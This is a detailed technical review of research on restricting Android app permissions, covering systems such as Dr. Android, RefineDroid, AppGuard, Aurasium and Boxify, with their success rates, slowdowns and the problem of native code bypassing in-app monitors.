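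AppGuard avoids this by needing no special permissions of its own. But the apps it monitors keep theirs, so a phone with ten rewritten apps still has ten programs with full Internet access. Mr. Hide would reduce that to one program. Jeon and colleagues argued that such a service is much simpler than a full app, and so easier to audit. They hoped that different parties would offer competing services for the same narrow permission. The documentation for *Redexer*, the public version of their tools, covers RefineDroid and Dr. Android but not the Mr. Hide service, which an auditor would most need to examine.

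Another objection was that a separate monitor can't read the app's memory. If a policy depends on what is happening inside the app, the app has to package the relevant information and send it to the monitor, which Backes and colleagues thought complicated and slow. This hardly matters for the five permissions that Jeon and colleagues built, because the service needs only the app's identity and its request. The service could even enforce some rules that depend on the app's past actions, such as AppGuard's limit on premium text messages. If the service sent the messages, it could count them, and the app couldn't reset the count.

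Mr. Hide cannot enforce some other policies. One is AppGuard's passphrase rule, because creating a passphrase involves no request to Mr. Hide. A monitor inside the app can also check which code made a call, whereas Mr. Hide cannot determine whether a request came from the app's own code or from an advertising library inside it, because Binder identifies only the app.

Backes and colleagues also pointed out that the monitor might not be ready when the app first needs it. Android connects an app to a service in the background, and the code that requests the connection has to finish before the connection becomes available. An app that tried to go online immediately would not yet be able to reach the monitor.

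Jeon and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2011. They solved it by starting the connection in the app's application class, which Android runs first, and then showing an extra screen with the message "Protected by Dr. Android and Mr. Hide". The connection is in place by the time that screen closes and the app's real first screen opens.

This works when the user taps the app's icon, though it adds a delay that users may notice. It doesn't work when another app opens one of the app's inner screens directly, because Android then skips the extra screen. Jeon and colleagues said they could support other ways of starting an app, but had not done so by 2012. Even in those cases the design fails safely, because an early request gets no answer and can't bypass the check.

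### Replacing Android's libraries

In practice, the amount of Android that hidelib had to imitate was a bigger problem than any of these objections, because an app's call fails if hidelib lacks the method. Sending requests to another process slowed individual operations by 10% to 50% in tests, which was less serious because the calls still worked.

For the Internet permission, Jeon and colleagues replaced the low-level classes that Android's networking code uses to reach the kernel and to encrypt connections. Most apps use these classes only through large Android libraries, which Dr. Android can't modify. Jeon and colleagues therefore changed the libraries' source code to use the replacement classes, recompiled it and put the result into hidelib. They didn't cover every method, and some apps behaved differently as a result.

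Mr. Hide's largest gap was its lack of support for WebView, the component that displays web pages inside an app and makes its own network connections. After rewriting, parts of Google Sky Map and Shazam showed placeholder text. Five other apps in the 2012 tests, including two Angry Birds games, had trouble displaying ads because their advertising libraries used WebView, which was a problem for developers who relied on ad revenue. Newer versions of Android had hooks for controlling WebView's connections, and Jeon and colleagues planned to use them.

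Their 2011 design handled ads separately. Its AdsPrivate permission let an app show AdMob ads without giving it Internet access. A Mr. Hide service requested the ad, sent AdMob only the developer's account number, and gave the app a finished picture. A second permission, AdsGeo, added the user's location to the request. Each permission is for one purpose, showing an ad, and reveals far less than access to AdMob's domain would. The ad permissions also took more work to maintain. The service couldn't display ads with several images or JavaScript, and it supported only AdMob. Jeon and colleagues also had to write a tool to recognize AdMob's code in two apps whose developers had scrambled its class names. Neither AdsPrivate nor AdsGeo is among the five permissions in the 2012 paper.

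Aurasium doesn't need such a library because it lets the app call the real Android code and intercepts the lower-level calls that code makes. Dr. Android would have to leave the permission in place to do the same, so the missing methods result from designing it to fail safely.

### Inferring narrow permissions from code

Someone has to write the list of domains that would replace the Internet permission. Users don't know which servers an app contacts, and developers may not either if they have included other companies' libraries. RefineDroid is designed to extract the list from the app's bytecode without running the app.

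RefineDroid uses a crude method to work out which domains an app may contact. An Android bytecode file keeps all the program's text in one table. RefineDroid collects every string in that table that a standard parser accepts as a web address, and assumes that the app may contact the domain in that address.

For other permissions, RefineDroid has to work out which values reach particular calls. For instance, an app that reads phone numbers from the address book first calls getColumnIndex() with the name of the field it needs. RefineDroid finds the names passed to that method using constant propagation, which traces fixed values through the code from where they first appear to where the program uses them. Sometimes the method alone is enough evidence, since an app that calls getDeviceId() is requesting the handset's identifier whatever the arguments.

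RefineDroid does not infer LocationBlock, because an app's code shows that it reads the location but not how precise the location has to be. Jeon and colleagues contrasted a navigation app, which would be useless with a 150-meter error, with an app that lists the five nearest post offices.

The researchers ran RefineDroid on the 24 most popular free apps in each category of Google Play on April 11, 2012, which came to 750 apps after they removed duplicates. The median app contained 8 domains, and the whole set contained 2,358. A few domains were common, such as google.com in 457 apps and admob.com in 324, but many appeared in only one or two.

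Other permissions looked even more excessive:

- **Contacts:** Android's contacts database had 79 fields, and many apps read only a few of them.
- **Phone state:** Of 16 items that the permission covered, most apps used very few. The handset's identifier was in twice as many apps as any other item.
- **System settings:** Apps typically changed two settings or fewer, and 44 apps held the permission without ever using it.

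Jeon and colleagues suggested that apps that used up to about 10 domains could list them individually, while the rest asked for full Internet access. Even eight domains is a long list for an installation screen that most people ignored. The researchers thought it might help to group common domains, such as those of advertisers, under one permission.

The domain counts are rough too. A web address in the code may be a link in help text or a label that the app never contacts. The domain android.com appeared in 207 apps, in many of them probably because Android's layout files use schemas.android.com as an identifier. RefineDroid can also undercount domains, because it misses any address that an app downloads or assembles while it runs.

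### How accurate the lists were

To check RefineDroid against real behavior, Jeon and colleagues used every feature they could reasonably reach in 14 apps and logged what the apps did. The apps contained 35 uses of the platform permissions under study. In 31 of these, Dr. Android could replace the permission with narrower ones, or in one case delete it, with little effect on the user. One exception was the ASTRO file manager, which needs access to the whole Internet because it lets people connect to any server they choose.

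That success rate is weak evidence about Android apps in general, because Jeon and colleagues picked apps that suited the permissions they had built and the limits of their tools. In their 2011 report, they used 19 top free apps and a different set of seven narrow permissions. They could fully replace 40 of 66 permission uses, and another 8 with some loss of function.

RefineDroid listed many more domains than the apps contacted. For the 11 apps whose Internet access Dr. Android could narrow, the lists add up to 120 domains, and the apps never contacted 104 of them during testing. They contacted only two domains that RefineDroid had missed. One app, Brightest Flashlight, contacted none of the 21 domains listed for it but did contact one that wasn't on the list.

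Jeon and colleagues counted the 104 as false positives, but found that the apps could generally have reached those domains under other conditions. Most belonged to advertisers or promoted the developer's other apps. The Amazon app chose from a large set of domains according to the country it was in, and the testers were in only one. The testers also didn't take costly actions such as completing a purchase, so a domain contacted only at that point would have counted as a false positive too. The researchers thought better analysis wouldn't have shortened the lists much, because the code could use most of the domains.

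RefineDroid tends to list too many domains rather than too few. This is convenient for someone rewriting an app, because an extra domain gives the app slightly more access than it needs, while a missing one breaks a feature. But it also means the list is closer to everything the developer provided for than to the minimum the app needs.

### The 2015 study of 1,227 apps

Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *On the Security and Engineering Implications of Finer-Grained Access Controls for Android*, thought that RefineDroid couldn't settle whether narrow permissions were practical, because it ignores calls with values it can't determine. A web browser goes wherever the user tells it, so almost none of its destinations are in its code. RefineDroid would list the few that are and make the browser seem to need only a handful of domains.

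Their own tool uses symbolic execution, which works through a program with symbols in place of unknown values and records what each value could be. For every call that opens a connection, it produces a pattern that covers all possible destinations. If it can't narrow them down, it reports that the app might connect anywhere. They started with 1,983 apps that had the Internet permission, from a random 2012 sample of Google Play, and the tool finished analyzing 1,227 of them within the one-hour limit.

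The tool could restrict every network call in only 483 of the apps, or 39.4%. Fratantonio and colleagues then looked at where the unknown destinations came from. Often an app contacted a fixed address, downloaded a page or settings file, and took the next address from that. When they counted a destination as known if they could identify its source, the figure rose to 828 apps, or 67.5%.

The paper emphasizes the higher figure, but that figure describes looser control. If an app takes its instructions from my.example.com, whoever runs that server can direct the app to any other server. A policy that lists only my.example.com will block the second connection, and a policy that allows whatever the server specifies hardly restricts the app.

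To test how enforcement would have worked, they also built a policy for each of the 1,227 apps from the domains their tool could identify. They then ran the apps in an emulator for up to two minutes with random taps and key presses, and compared the connections with the policies. In 1,002 apps, or 81.6%, the policy allowed every connection. If the system had asked the user about each unlisted domain, 96.3% of the apps would have produced at most one question, and none more than four.

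Those two minutes exercised only about a quarter of the apps' methods, so regular use would probably bring more questions. But many of the gaps looked fixable. Fratantonio and colleagues examined 23 of the 225 apps that broke their policies. In 19, the missing domain was in the code or a configuration file, where the developer could easily have found it. The other 4 had received it over the network.

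Of the policies, 87.8% had no more than two domains, typically one for the developer and one for an advertising service. This is far below RefineDroid's median of 8, partly because the newer tool counts only addresses that reach a network call, while RefineDroid counts every address in the text. RefineDroid's sample also consisted of the most popular apps in each category, whereas the 2015 sample was random and excluded its largest apps because they exceeded the time limit. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledged that they had not covered complex apps such as Facebook's.

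Their count also has a weakness like the one they found in RefineDroid. It includes the 399 apps in which the tool couldn't trace every destination even to its source. A destination the tool can't identify doesn't make a policy longer, so some of the short policies are incomplete. Still, both studies found that a typical app names only a few domains, and the 2015 tests suggest that a list drawn from the code is a good first draft for a developer to correct.

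It is less useful against a developer who means harm. A tool that reads an app's code can list the servers the app contacts but can't determine which ones it should contact, so a spying app's own server would appear on the list with the others. Fratantonio and colleagues still saw some benefit, because the developer would have to either name the server or ask for access to the whole Internet, and investigators who later identified the server could find every app that listed it.

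## Laboratory tests: success rates, crashes and slowdown

The papers on Aurasium and AppGuard both report success rates above 99% from tests on thousands of apps, but they define success differently. A rewritten app may be a valid package that won't start, it may start and then crash, or it may keep running but no longer do what the user installed it for. A script can check thousands of apps for bad packages, failed starts and crashes, but checking whether an app still does its job usually takes a person who knows what that job is.

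| System | Package builds | App starts | App does not crash | App still does its job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurasium | 3,476 of 3,491 store apps; 1,258 of 1,260 malware samples | 3,189 of 3,189 | No count | No systematic test |
| AppGuard | 25,482 of 25,482 | No separate count | 23,213 of 23,373 | A few case studies |
| RetroSkeleton (network policy) | 1,092 of 1,119 | 1,086 of 1,092 | 1,086 of 1,092 | No systematic test |
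| I-ARM-Droid | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | No systematic test |
| Dr. Android | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | No crashes reported | 7 of 14 with no reported fault |

RetroSkeleton's developers checked for starting and crashing in a single test, so the same figure appears twice.

### Producing a valid package

Aurasium's 99% success rate is the share of apps it could repackage. Xu and colleagues ran its scripts on apps from a third-party store and on known malware. Across both groups, the scripts failed on 17 packages because of bugs in apktool, the program that unpacks the apps.

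The malware figure of 99.8% is the share of samples to which Aurasium could add its monitor. Xu and colleagues did not report how many attacks the monitor then stopped, but they showed it catching a few, including a trojan called FakePlayer that tried to text a premium-rate number.

AppGuard produced valid bytecode for every app that Backes and colleagues collected from Google Play and the SlideMe store. Both tools add much the same code to every app and change very little of the developer's own, so few errors are likely at this stage. AppGuard added an average of 3.7 KB of bytecode.

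RetroSkeleton changes calls throughout an app, which gives it more chances to fail. Its developers picked 1,200 free apps at random from Google Play, discarded those that didn't work in an emulator before rewriting, and applied four policies to each of the remaining 1,119. With three of the policies, RetroSkeleton produced a package for every app. With the fourth, which asked the user about network connections, it failed on 27 apps that contained native code. This policy required a replacement for each native method, but an obfuscation tool had given classes and packages in these apps clashing names, so the replacements wouldn't compile. RetroSkeleton stopped because it couldn't guarantee that it had covered every native method.

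### Rewriting on the phone itself

Bartel, Allix and colleagues (2012), in *In-Vivo Bytecode Instrumentation for Improving Privacy on Android Smartphones in Uncertain Environments*, tried to do all the rewriting on the phone. They wanted to avoid sending apps to an outside service, which some countries' laws and some app stores' terms forbade. Phones then had much less memory for this work than desktop computers.

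Their process had five steps:

1. Convert the app's Dalvik bytecode to ordinary Java bytecode.
2. Change the Java bytecode, using either a light tool called ASM or a more powerful one called Soot.
3. Convert the result back to Dalvik bytecode.
4. Build a new package.
5. Sign it.

The test used 130 apps, chosen at random from the 500 most popular, and three devices. The oldest phone, which limited each program to 24 MB of working memory, couldn't finish the first step for any app. The other two devices were a phone with a 32 MB limit and a tablet with a 48 MB limit. With ASM, one completed all five steps for 33 apps (25%) and the other for 39 (30%), though the paper's text and tables differ on which device had which result. With Soot, the phone completed all five steps for 3 apps and the tablet for 19.

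*Improving Privacy on Android Smartphones Through In-Vivo Bytecode Instrumentation* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reported that a desktop computer could do the first conversion for all 130 apps, so the apps themselves were not the main obstacle. In both versions, the researchers called the approach feasible because they expected phones to get more memory and the tools to become less wasteful. That forecast was reasonable, but at the time their process failed on most of the apps.

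AppGuard avoided the problem by editing Dalvik bytecode directly instead of converting it to Java bytecode and back. On a Galaxy Nexus phone, it took between 2.6 seconds (a barcode scanner) and 44.3 seconds (Instagram) to rewrite each of 15 apps. On the phone with the 32 MB limit, Bartel and colleagues' process took a median of two minutes for the apps it could finish with ASM.

### Starting, and surviving random taps

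Android's developer tools include a program called Monkey, which sends an app a stream of random touches and system events. It works without any information about the app, so researchers can run it unattended on thousands of apps.

Xu and colleagues ran 3,189 of their repackaged store apps on a Nexus S phone, sending each one 500 random events. They left out the rest because those apps had no screen to launch or clashed with a version already on the phone. For this test they built a version of Aurasium that logged each call it intercepted, and all 3,189 apps produced at least one log entry. This is good evidence that the apps started with the monitor in place, but it doesn't show how many crashed later. They collected logs they could have used to count crashes, and said the testing had exposed several bugs, but they published no crash count and no comparison with the original apps.

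Backes and colleagues compared apps before and after rewriting them with AppGuard. They first sent 1,000 random events to each of 25,482 original apps, and 2,109 (about 8%) crashed. A crash count for rewritten apps alone would therefore not show how many crashes AppGuard caused. Of the 23,373 apps that didn't crash, 23,213 (99.3%) also ran without crashing after rewriting.

They gave three causes for the 160 new crashes:

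- Most of these apps didn't properly handle the exceptions that AppGuard throws when it blocks a call. Backes and colleagues said that popular apps didn't have this fault.
- Some apps checked their own signature and shut down when they found a different one.
- In rare cases, a substitute value broke an assumption elsewhere in the app.

The blocked calls and substitute values mean that AppGuard was enforcing policies during at least part of the test, which is more likely to disrupt an app than monitoring alone. Some of the 160 may also have crashed by chance, since an app with an intermittent fault can survive one run and crash in the next even without being rewritten. Backes and colleagues reported no second run of the unmodified apps, which would have shown how often this happens.

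RetroSkeleton's success rate depended on the policy. More than 99% of the rewritten apps launched and ran without crashing under three of its policies, but 93.2% did under the fourth, which replaced unencrypted web addresses with encrypted ones. Most of the failures across all four policies came from one bug. RetroSkeleton sometimes updated only one of two registers that referred to the same new object, and Android rejected those apps when it checked their bytecode before running them. The encryption policy triggered the bug most often because it replaced many of the methods that create objects.

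Other failures came from the policies' own code. The translation policy started a new background thread for every piece of text, so an app that set many labels at once could hit the thread limit. A success rate therefore depends on the policy as well as the rewriter, and a stricter or clumsier policy can lower it.

### What random taps miss

A rewritten app mostly behaves differently from the original when it makes a sensitive call, so a test is informative only if the app makes such calls. Xu and colleagues recorded which permissions 3,031 of their apps used under Monkey:

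| Permission | Apps that requested it | Apps that used it during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 2,686 | 1,305 (49%) |
| Phone state | 1,243 | 378 (30%) |
| Location (GPS) | 846 | 132 (16%) |

Some of these apps may never have used the permission, since developers often request more than they need. In others, the random taps probably never reached the feature that uses it. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that Monkey can't exercise every path through an app and that their counts were probably too low. Random taps are also unlikely to get past a login screen, and much of what a banking or messaging app does requires logging in.

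More taps would improve coverage, but a crash test still can't detect a feature that fails without crashing the app. When AppGuard withheld the contacts, Twitter's app kept running without its friend-finding feature. A crash test would count that as a success, and would also pass a weather app that showed no weather.

### Whether the app still does its job

The Monkey test by Backes and colleagues suggests only that rewriting rarely makes an app crash. They stated that it did not check whether the rewritten app behaved the same as the original, yet their report's introduction claims that for the vast majority of 25,000 apps, rewriting "does not break functionality". Their evidence about functionality comes from a few hand-picked case studies, such as the weather app.

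It isn't always clear what should count as broken. If a user blocks an app's Internet access and the app then can't load the news, the policy has worked. The RetroSkeleton paper raises this question about its own results but doesn't settle it. It does confirm that the policies took effect; the encryption policy, for instance, changed at least one web address in 226 of the 1,119 apps. A useful test has to separate the losses the user asked for from those the rewriter caused by accident, which Monkey can't do.

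Jeon and colleagues came closest with Dr. Android, because they tested by hand. They used each original app until they understood what every screen did. They then repeated the same actions in the rewritten version and checked that the expected buttons and menus appeared and worked correctly.

Nearly every screen worked as before, but the lack of support for WebView caused visible faults in 7 of the 14 apps. In five of those seven, it affected the advertisements, which many users would not mind losing.

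Dr. Android's 50% comes from a much stricter test than the 99%. It may still overstate how well Dr. Android works, because Jeon and colleagues deliberately chose apps that fitted the limits of their tools. On the other hand, a single gap caused all seven faults, and Aurasium and AppGuard leave WebView in place, so there is no reason to expect the same gap in them. Nobody ran a comparable test on either system, so the 99% and the 50% can't show which system broke fewer features.

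The other manual tests were less demanding. I-ARM-Droid's developers picked 30 apps at random from the 100 most popular free ones and used each until it made a call that their tool intercepted. But the inserted code only logged the call and then ran the original method, so it blocked nothing. Bartel and colleagues checked that one app worked after being rewritten with their ad remover and one after being rewritten with their permission policy.

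### Slowdown

In a table comparing their system with others, Backes and colleagues listed slowdowns of 14% to 35% for Aurasium, 10% to 50% for Dr. Android, 16% for I-ARM-Droid and 1% to 21% for AppGuard. Each group had measured its own system with microbenchmarks, small tests that time a single operation, usually by repeating it many times. These are the times behind the figures for three of the systems, with the percentages worked out again from the times:

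| System and operation | Before | After | Slowdown as printed | Slowdown from the times | Added per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurasium: 200 requests for device details | 106 ms | 143 ms | 35% | 35% | 0.19 ms |
| Aurasium: 200 requests for the last location | 41 ms | 55 ms | 34% | 34% | 0.07 ms |
| Aurasium: 200 contact queries | 1,270 ms | 1,340 ms | 14% | 5.5% | 0.35 ms |
| AppGuard: create a socket | 0.0186 ms | 0.0212 ms | 21.4% | 14% | 0.003 ms |
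| AppGuard: database query | 19.5229 ms | 19.4987 ms | 0.8% | −0.1% | None |
| AppGuard: open the camera | 74.498 ms | 79.476 ms | 6.4% | 6.7% | 5 ms |
| Dr. Android: load 100 web pages | 16.241 s | 20.252 s | 25% | 25% | 40 ms |
| Dr. Android: 100 contact queries | 0.634 s | 0.953 s | 50% | 50% | 3.2 ms |
| Dr. Android: 10 location updates | 15.004 s | 19.407 s | 29% | 29% | 440 ms |
| Dr. Android: 1,000 ringtone changes | 1.257 s | 1.382 s | 10% | 10% | 0.13 ms |

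Some of the printed percentages don't match the times beside them. Going by the times, Aurasium's contact query slowed by about 5.5% rather than the printed 14%, and AppGuard's socket call slowed by about 14% rather than 21.4%. AppGuard's database query was very slightly faster after rewriting, although the table lists an overhead of 0.8%. Neither paper explains the differences. The slowdowns calculated from the times range from about 5% to 35% for Aurasium and from zero to about 14% for AppGuard.

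The ranges are a poor way to rank the systems because the groups timed different operations on different phones. AppGuard's figures also exclude the time taken by the policy check. Backes and colleagues switched the policies off for these measurements because a blocked call usually finishes sooner than a real one, which would have made AppGuard look faster than it was.

Contact queries allow a fairer comparison between Aurasium and Dr. Android, because both were tested on a Nexus S and an unmodified query took about 6.3 ms in both tests. Aurasium added 0.35 ms and Dr. Android added 3.2 ms, roughly nine times as much. The queries may not have been identical, but a large gap is expected because Dr. Android has to send each request to another process and wait for the answer.

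### Why users would notice less

A microbenchmark runs almost nothing except the operation that the monitor slows down, while real apps spend most of their time on other things, such as drawing the screen or waiting for the user. Aurasium made a request for device details take 35% longer, but this added only a fifth of a millisecond, so an app that makes the request once when it opens won't feel any slower.

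A tiny delay can also look large as a percentage when the original operation is very short. AppGuard's 14% on creating a socket amounts to less than three millionths of a second, and the app still has to connect the socket and wait for a reply. For comparison, loading a page from a server on the local network took about 160 ms in Dr. Android's test before any rewriting. I-ARM-Droid's 16% comes from a program that joined a million characters together one at a time, and the million extra method calls added 110 ms in total.

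Xu and colleagues also ran two ordinary benchmark apps under Aurasium. The score on one fell from 2,900 to 2,892 points, and the time for a calculation in the other rose from 1,280 to 1,293 ms. These tests understate the slowdown in a typical app, because benchmark apps mostly do arithmetic and seldom call the services that Aurasium monitors. The true figure probably falls between the results of the two kinds of test. None of the groups timed everyday tasks in everyday apps. Xu, Backes, Jeon and their colleagues all relied on their own impression that the rewritten apps felt about as fast as before.

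The table doesn't cover the delays most likely to bother users, including Dr. Android's pause at startup and the time it takes to read and answer an Aurasium prompt. Reading and answering a prompt takes thousands of times longer than the interception.

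## Why native code defeats a monitor inside the app, and Boxify's answer

A monitor inside an app is safe only if the app can't change or bypass it. Java's rules provide much of that protection against bytecode, but they don't apply to native code, which can change any of the process's memory, including the monitor's, and make system calls directly.

The kernel can't make up for this, because it isolates processes from each other but doesn't separate pieces of code within the same process. It can identify the user ID behind a request to open a connection, but the monitor and the app share that ID, so it can't determine whether the monitor approved the request.

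Xu and colleagues explain that native code could undo Aurasium's redirection of calls, avoid the redirected functions, or alter the monitor's own code and data. More checks inside the app wouldn't solve the problem, because they would be in the same memory. For example, Aurasium may store the user's saved answers in a file in the app's own folder. To protect that file, it intercepts the function that opens files and lets only its own code open it. This keeps Java code out, but native code could still open the file by undoing or avoiding the interception.

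In the Boxify paper, Backes and colleagues describe an arms race between hostile apps and the monitors placed inside them, in which native code gives the attacker the advantage. Earlier, in 2013, Hao, Singh and Du evaluated access control by bytecode rewriting and found that apps could bypass incomplete implementations.

### Detecting native code, then asking the user

Xu and colleagues had one thing in their favor. Android starts every app in Java, so an app has to load its first native code by a known route, and Aurasium is running before the app can do so. Aurasium is therefore certain to detect the first attempt. The hard part is deciding what to do next, and they considered three responses:

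- **Refuse all native code.** This would stop the attack, but it would also crash legitimate apps that need their native libraries.
- **Decide which libraries are safe.** This would repeat the long contest between antivirus software and malware, with attackers disguising their code until it passed.
- **Let native code run with limited power.** Software would translate the machine code as it ran, and keep it from writing to the monitor's memory or making system calls directly.

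They preferred the third response but had no time to build it. Aurasium instead asks the user whether to load the library, and warns that loading it could make Aurasium ineffective from then on. Users have no way to judge a library they can't read, and the choice is all-or-nothing, like the one on Android's installation screen. Users can accept everything the library might do or, most likely, lose the app.

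AppGuard only warns the user when an app tries to run untrusted native code. Backes and colleagues could have blocked such code by intercepting the Java method that loads libraries, but considered this impractical for much the same reason as Xu and colleagues.

Sorting safe libraries from dangerous ones is still difficult. In *The Dark Side of Native Code on Android*, Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues (2025) put well-known public exploits into the native code of test apps and submitted the apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Half of the apps went undetected, and only one program caught each of the others.

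### How many apps a ban would affect

To see how much native code mattered, AppGuard's developers counted the apps in their collection that included native libraries:

| Store | All apps | Games | Other apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 2,212 of 9,508 (23%) | 1,110 of 2,838 (39%) | 1,102 of 6,670 (17%) |
| SlideMe | 1,693 of 15,974 (11%) | 1,244 of 5,920 (21%) | 449 of 10,054 (4%) |
| Both | 3,905 of 25,482 (15%) | 2,354 of 8,758 (27%) | 1,551 of 16,724 (9%) |

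They had expected a lower figure because an earlier study had reported 5%. They attributed the difference to games, many of which rely on native game engines for speed. Excluding games, the share fell to 9%, so they called AppGuard a safe solution for over 90% of the remaining apps.

That conclusion is too generous. People do install games, and the 9% depends heavily on SlideMe, a much less important store than Google Play. More importantly, the count measures how many existing apps a ban would disrupt. It doesn't measure how many apps could defeat the monitor, since a developer who wants to do that can add a native library.

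Later studies found native code in more apps. *Going Native* (2016) examined 1.2 million apps and identified 446,000 (37%) that potentially used it. *A Risk Estimation Study of Native Code Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* (2024) found native libraries in 38,384 of 100,000 apps. The share is higher among popular apps. Ruggia and colleagues found native code in 57% of the 27,665 apps they downloaded from among the most popular free ones on Google Play.

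The most recent figure comes from *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for native libraries that developers had compiled without the usual speed optimizations. It found at least one such library in 91.7% of 830 top-ranked apps collected from Google Play in July 2025. At least 91.7% of those apps therefore contain native code, even if the researchers' tool misjudged how some of the libraries had been compiled.

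These samples are too different to show a steady rise, but a ban on native code that would have affected about a quarter of Google Play's apps in 2013 would now affect nearly all of the most popular ones. Many developers probably never chose to write native code and only included it through libraries. Hu and colleagues found one crash-reporting library in 146 of the apps they studied and a Unity game engine library in 141.

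Restricting native code looks more promising than banning it. *Going Native* found that native code often does work that needs Android permissions, so taking away all its permissions would break apps. The paper's alternative, a policy generated automatically from observed app behavior, blocked many kinds of malicious behavior and still allowed everything observed in 99.77% of the benign apps. But a policy like this needs an enforcer that native code can't disable, which rules out a monitor in the same process.

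### What an in-app monitor can still do

An in-app monitor still restrains apps that collect too much data through Android's ordinary methods, as Twitter's app did. This includes some apps with native libraries. For example, if a game uses native code only to draw its graphics, the monitor still handles its requests for contacts or location.

The same can apply to malware. Ruggia and colleagues found that malicious apps often use native code to call Android's own methods for reading private data, apparently to make the calls harder for analysts to find. AppGuard's second version should cover such calls, so the malware would escape only if its author had also planned to evade a monitor.

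By 2013, AppGuard's developers had not detected any app that explicitly tried to get around their system. This is mildly reassuring about apps in use then, but few malware authors yet had a reason to prepare for AppGuard, and the developers didn't describe a systematic search.

### Four objectives

Boxify came from Saarland University in 2015. Three of AppGuard's developers, Backes, Hammer and von Styp-Rekowsky, built it with two colleagues. They now assumed that an app had full control of its own process and could change its code while running. They still trusted Android itself, including the kernel, and they set four objectives:

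1. **No change to the phone's software.** The system must run on ordinary Android without administrator-level control.
2. **No change to the app.** Users must be able to run the developer's code as it is.
3. **A robust monitor.** A strong boundary, such as the one between processes, must separate the monitor from the app, and the app must not be able to bypass the monitor by using native code.
4. **Secure isolation.** The monitor must check every interaction between the app and Android. If it can't check some channel, the app must have no useful access through that channel.

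They compared the existing designs against these objectives:

| Design | Phone unchanged | App unchanged | Robust monitor | Secure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensions to Android | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor inside the app (Aurasium, AppGuard) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Monitor in a separate process (Mr. Hide) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Boxify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mr. Hide fails the last test even though it removes its apps' platform permissions. An app without permissions can still send Binder messages to other programs and open some files. Researchers had shown that such apps could invade users' privacy or gain further access, so Backes and colleagues wanted a process with far less access than these apps have.

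### A process with almost no access

Android had offered such a process since version 4.1. A developer can mark part of an app to run as an isolated process, which Android starts under a temporary, randomly chosen user ID. The process has no permissions, whatever permissions the app's manifest lists. It can't use the network, Bluetooth or external storage, or open the app's private files. Android also blocks it from starting other apps' screens, connecting to their services or reading their databases.

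Google intended isolated processes for code that handles untrusted content and is likely to contain security flaws. Their main user was the Chrome browser, which displays web pages in them so that a malicious page that exploits a bug gains very little.

Backes and colleagues saw that an isolated process could hold a whole app. Boxify starts with an app that can do almost nothing and grants each operation it needs, whereas earlier systems tried to take some access away from apps that started with broad access. An ordinary app can't work in an isolated process by itself. For example, it can't even open its own second screen. Most of the work in building Boxify therefore went into giving apps back what they need to function.

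### How an app runs inside Boxify

Boxify is an ordinary Android app that the user installs. Its main process, the Broker, holds the permissions and makes the decisions. Each app it monitors runs in an isolated process, called a Target. Suppose an app in Boxify requests the phone's location:

1. The Broker starts a new Target, and Boxify's code there sets up interceptors for system calls and Binder messages.
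2. The Broker tells the Target to load the app, using the same command that Android uses when it starts an app normally. The app's code runs unmodified.
3. The app looks up the location service in Android's directory of system services. Boxify has replaced the app's reference to that directory with a reference to the Broker, so the lookup goes there.
4. The Broker gives the app a reference that leads back to the Broker, and the app's location request follows it.
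5. The Broker decodes the request and checks it against the policy. It can refuse, return a made-up location, or request the real one from Android with its own permission.
6. The app receives the answer as if it had come from the location service.

The Broker replaces the app's name with Boxify's in outgoing messages and reverses the change in messages that come back, so to Android, all the traffic appears to belong to Boxify. Backes and colleagues compare this to a home router letting several computers share one Internet address.

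Decoding Binder messages was laborious in Aurasium. Boxify uses Android's own decoding routines, and its developers automatically generated most of the remaining code for this layer for each Android version.

For files and network connections, Boxify redirects calls to the C library, much as Aurasium does. Native code that gets around the redirection has all the app's permissions in Aurasium, but in Boxify it has only the access of an isolated process, so Android refuses its network connections and location requests. Boxify redirects calls so that the app works, and doesn't rely on the redirection for security.

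This also let the developers leave many calls unintercepted. If an isolated process is already allowed to make a call, intercepting it adds no protection, since a hostile app could remove the interception and make the call anyway. For example, when an app asks to open one of its files, the Broker opens it and passes the open file to the Target. The app can then read and write the file without going through the Broker.

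### What the Broker can enforce

Every request for access goes through one place, so new policies needed little code. The developers needed 351 lines of Java to recreate an earlier Android extension that let users choose which personal data each app could read and substitute made-up data for the rest.

A second extension, written in 986 lines of code, gave business apps their own contacts and calendar. These apps could work with each other, but they were hidden from the rest of the phone and could not access the user's private data. The same method could give an untrusted app an empty address book, so a user could try the app without risk to their real contacts.

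Boxify can also run apps the user never installed on the phone in the usual way. An app store can run inside it and install other apps there. Because Boxify leaves the developer's package unchanged, it avoids the practical problems of a rewritten package. Backes and colleagues noted in a 2016 summary that it also avoids the legal doubts about rewriting.

But the Broker, like Mr. Hide, controls only operations that cross the boundary between it and the app, so it can't enforce rules about what happens entirely inside the app, such as AppGuard's passphrase rule. An interceptor in the Target could check passphrases, but native code could disable that check, as it could in AppGuard.

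### Speed and crashes

Backes and colleagues measured Boxify on a Nexus 5 phone with Android 4.4.4. These are some of their results:

| Operation | Without Boxify | With Boxify | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the camera | 103.24 ms | 104.48 ms | 1.24 ms |
| Look up contacts | 7.63 ms | 8.55 ms | 0.92 ms |
| Create a socket | 120.83 ms | 121.58 ms | 0.75 ms |
| Open a file | 0.010 ms | 0.123 ms | 0.113 ms |
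| Create a folder | 0.088 ms | 0.199 ms | 0.111 ms |

Inside Boxify, a request to one of Android's services took about a millisecond longer, an increase of 12% for the contact lookup and around 1% for the slower operations. Opening a file took 13 times as long, but this added only a tenth of a millisecond, the time for a message to the Broker and back, and reading the file afterwards was no slower. Four general benchmark apps scored less than 5% lower. So moving the monitor to another process didn't have to make apps noticeably slower, at least on a 2013 phone that was faster than the ones used to test Dr. Android.

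Compatibility was the larger problem. Boxify's developers ran 1,079 of the most popular free apps from August 2014 and sent each one 500 random events. 93 of the apps (8.6%) crashed. Most failures came from unusual system calls or rarely used Android features that the Broker didn't yet handle. Others came from apps that expected to read system information that the prototype didn't provide.

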